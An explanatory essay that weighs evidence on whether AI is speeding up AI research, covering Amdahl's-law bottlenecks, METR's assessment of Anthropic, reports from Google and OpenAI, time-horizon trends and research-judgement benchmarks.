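Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI speeds up nine of them tenfold but can't help with the tenth. The project now takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 weeks, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. In general:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

If AI does nine weeks of a ten-week project a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.09 weeks, which is about 9.2 times faster overall. Even if AI did that work instantly, the other week would remain, so the project could not be more than ten times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

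The result seems to support those who doubt that a few research skills are enough, provided that AI can't speed up the last week's work. Supporters of the explosion argument can reply that AI may learn to do that work too. After the hundredfold speed-up, the tenth week takes up nearly all the remaining time, so researchers have a strong reason to concentrate on it. If they speed up half of that week's work tenfold, the whole project will go 15.6 times as fast as it did originally. Making the other nine weeks' work ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9.

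How well this reply works depends on what takes up the slow week. If it is work that requires a skill, such as choosing which experiment to run, developers may be able to train that skill. If it is waiting for a training run to finish or for new chips to arrive, a more skilled researcher can help only by finding a way to use fewer chips or shorter runs.

### When one skill can replace another

The ten-week example also assumes that researchers need every part of the work in fixed amounts, but they can often trade one part for another. Someone who can test ideas quickly doesn't have to be as good at choosing them.

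Suppose a person's ideas succeed one time in five and a machine's succeed one time in 20. If the machine can test 20 ideas in the time the person tests five, its speed makes up for its weaker judgement and they make discoveries at the same rate. But if each test needs so much computing power that the machine can also test only five, it finds one good idea for every four the person finds.

The table shows how much the rule for combining skills matters. In each case, coding and choosing experiments are equally important, and AI makes coding 100 times faster but leaves choosing experiments unchanged.

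| How the skills combine | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| Either skill can fully replace the other | 50.5 |
| Each can partly replace the other (square root of their product) | 10 |
| Every project needs both, but researchers can move their time from coding to choosing | 1.98 |
| Every project needs both, and nobody can do any more choosing than before | 1 |

Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has explored a version of the third case. If half of the work isn't coding, and every project needs this non-coding work, faster coding can at most double the output. He notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

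Nobody knows which row best describes AI research, and the answer probably changes as AI improves. Coding and judgement may replace each other quite well while experiments are small, but much less well once the promising ideas need large training runs.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

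The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

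Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

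The estimate also relies on a composite index, and equal steps on that index don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. We can't resolve this problem from the published figure alone, though the redacted evidence may help.

If the figure is right, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

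1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, progress in algorithms has to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, as in the second row of the table above, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
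3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may need to be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. This agreement gives Cotra's model some support, but not strong support, because people's impressions of their own productivity are unreliable and the model's assumptions are loose. Cotra also cautions that a tenfold rise is more like giving each researcher ten days to think and work for every day that passes outside than like giving each one nine new colleagues, since no amount of hiring could provide that extra time.

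Tom Davidson has modelled intelligence explosions for several years. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second stage, he argues that a doubling of progress without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest bottleneck views, in which extra labour is nearly useless unless compute grows with it. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and that an explosion is "far from inevitable".

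His inference about bottlenecks depends on the size of the speed-up. If the true figure were 1.1, at the bottom of METR's range, a strong bottleneck would be hard to rule out. But Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never sped up further, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

The Anthropic evidence suggests that today's uneven models already have enough research skills to speed up a company whose staff supply the skills the models lack. It doesn't show whether the models' skills would be enough without the staff.

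### Google, OpenAI and the forecasters

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is the clearest sign that skill at coding alone isn't enough to speed up AI progress. If writing code is a third of the work, making it instantaneous would make the whole at most 50 per cent faster, and reviewing and correcting the code would use up some of that gain.

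In late November, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors. His remark and the October finding could both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress steady. Or the situation may have changed between October and November. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it makes the October finding harder to rely on.

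OpenAI's account falls between the two. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an automated "research intern" that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company expected overall progress to increase less than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

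In November OpenAI published a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after training). So even within AI research and coding, the same agents are good at some jobs and poor at others.

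In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That favours the explosion argument, since AI researchers can supply ideas much more easily than chips. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If testing ideas requires compute, research skill and compute can only partly replace each other.

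The most dramatic forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

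Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast shouldn't count as separate evidence for the speed-up. Davidson, who read the same METR assessment, is less confident than they seem to be that progress will keep accelerating. Much of the disagreement is about whether the skills that AI still lacks will improve in time, and you can't tell that from a composite index.

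### Longer tasks

METR also measures how long a task AI can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

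Unlike an IQ, a time horizon has a natural zero and a familiar unit, but the units may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So time horizons can double at a steady rate while the gains in ability vary quite a lot in size.

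The trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend might also be biased if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which the analysis couldn't rule out.

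Real work appears to be harder for AI agents than METR's benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time in internal work at OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies actual task lengths of about 12 and nine minutes.

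The gap is probably smaller than that. The 26.7 hours is an estimate derived from a capability index, and some of the jobs that employees give an agent may be impossible, which would lower the success rate whatever the agent's ability. An 80 per cent horizon is also much shorter than a 50 per cent one, so agents can complete nearly half of OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks and still have such a short 80 per cent horizon. Still, if an AI fails one in five short jobs, someone has to notice the failures, and that person's time becomes part of the slow week.

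A long horizon on checkable tasks also can't show that an AI has every skill research needs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the horizon could become infinite without anything else becoming infinite. The model would only need to be completely reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It might still be unable to keep what it learns or to come up with an original idea.

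### Judging which research is worth doing

Commentators most often name choosing a good research direction as the missing skill, and it is hard to train because nobody can check the answer quickly. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

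*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that measures research judgement directly by asking models which proposal is better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score 60 per cent or more about one time in 25, and the chance that at least one would do so rises with the number of models tested. The best model may therefore have hardly any skill at the task.

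Newer models did no better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports that two scored near chance and Astra scored below it. The abilities that made Astra so good at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments didn't help it on TASTE.

This is the best evidence that the skills involved in AI research don't all rise together, but it comes from a small test. All the proposals were about safety, and the answers counted as right were experts' opinions, which could be wrong. People scored 77 per cent, so they often disagreed with those opinions too. A stronger test would compare the models' choices with how the research turned out.

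Poor judgement also needn't stop a laboratory with enough compute to try both proposals in every pair. It would run twice as many experiments but never miss the better proposal. Trying a hundred ideas, however, would take a hundred times as much compute as trying only the best one. How much judgement matters therefore depends on how scarce compute is, and according to Kaplan it is scarce.

### Abilities outside AI research

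Even if AI systems had every skill needed to improve themselves through AI research, their other abilities might lag behind. Recent progress has come largely from training on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI good at work with no clear way to rate the results. In that case, efficiency could rise sharply while a broader measure of ability levelled off.

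*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory research and six years of trials. If AI does the research a hundred times faster, the drug still takes just over six years.

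Better judgement could help more than speed here. Suppose one drug in ten succeeds in its trials. If an AI chose candidates well enough for five in ten to succeed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many working drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.
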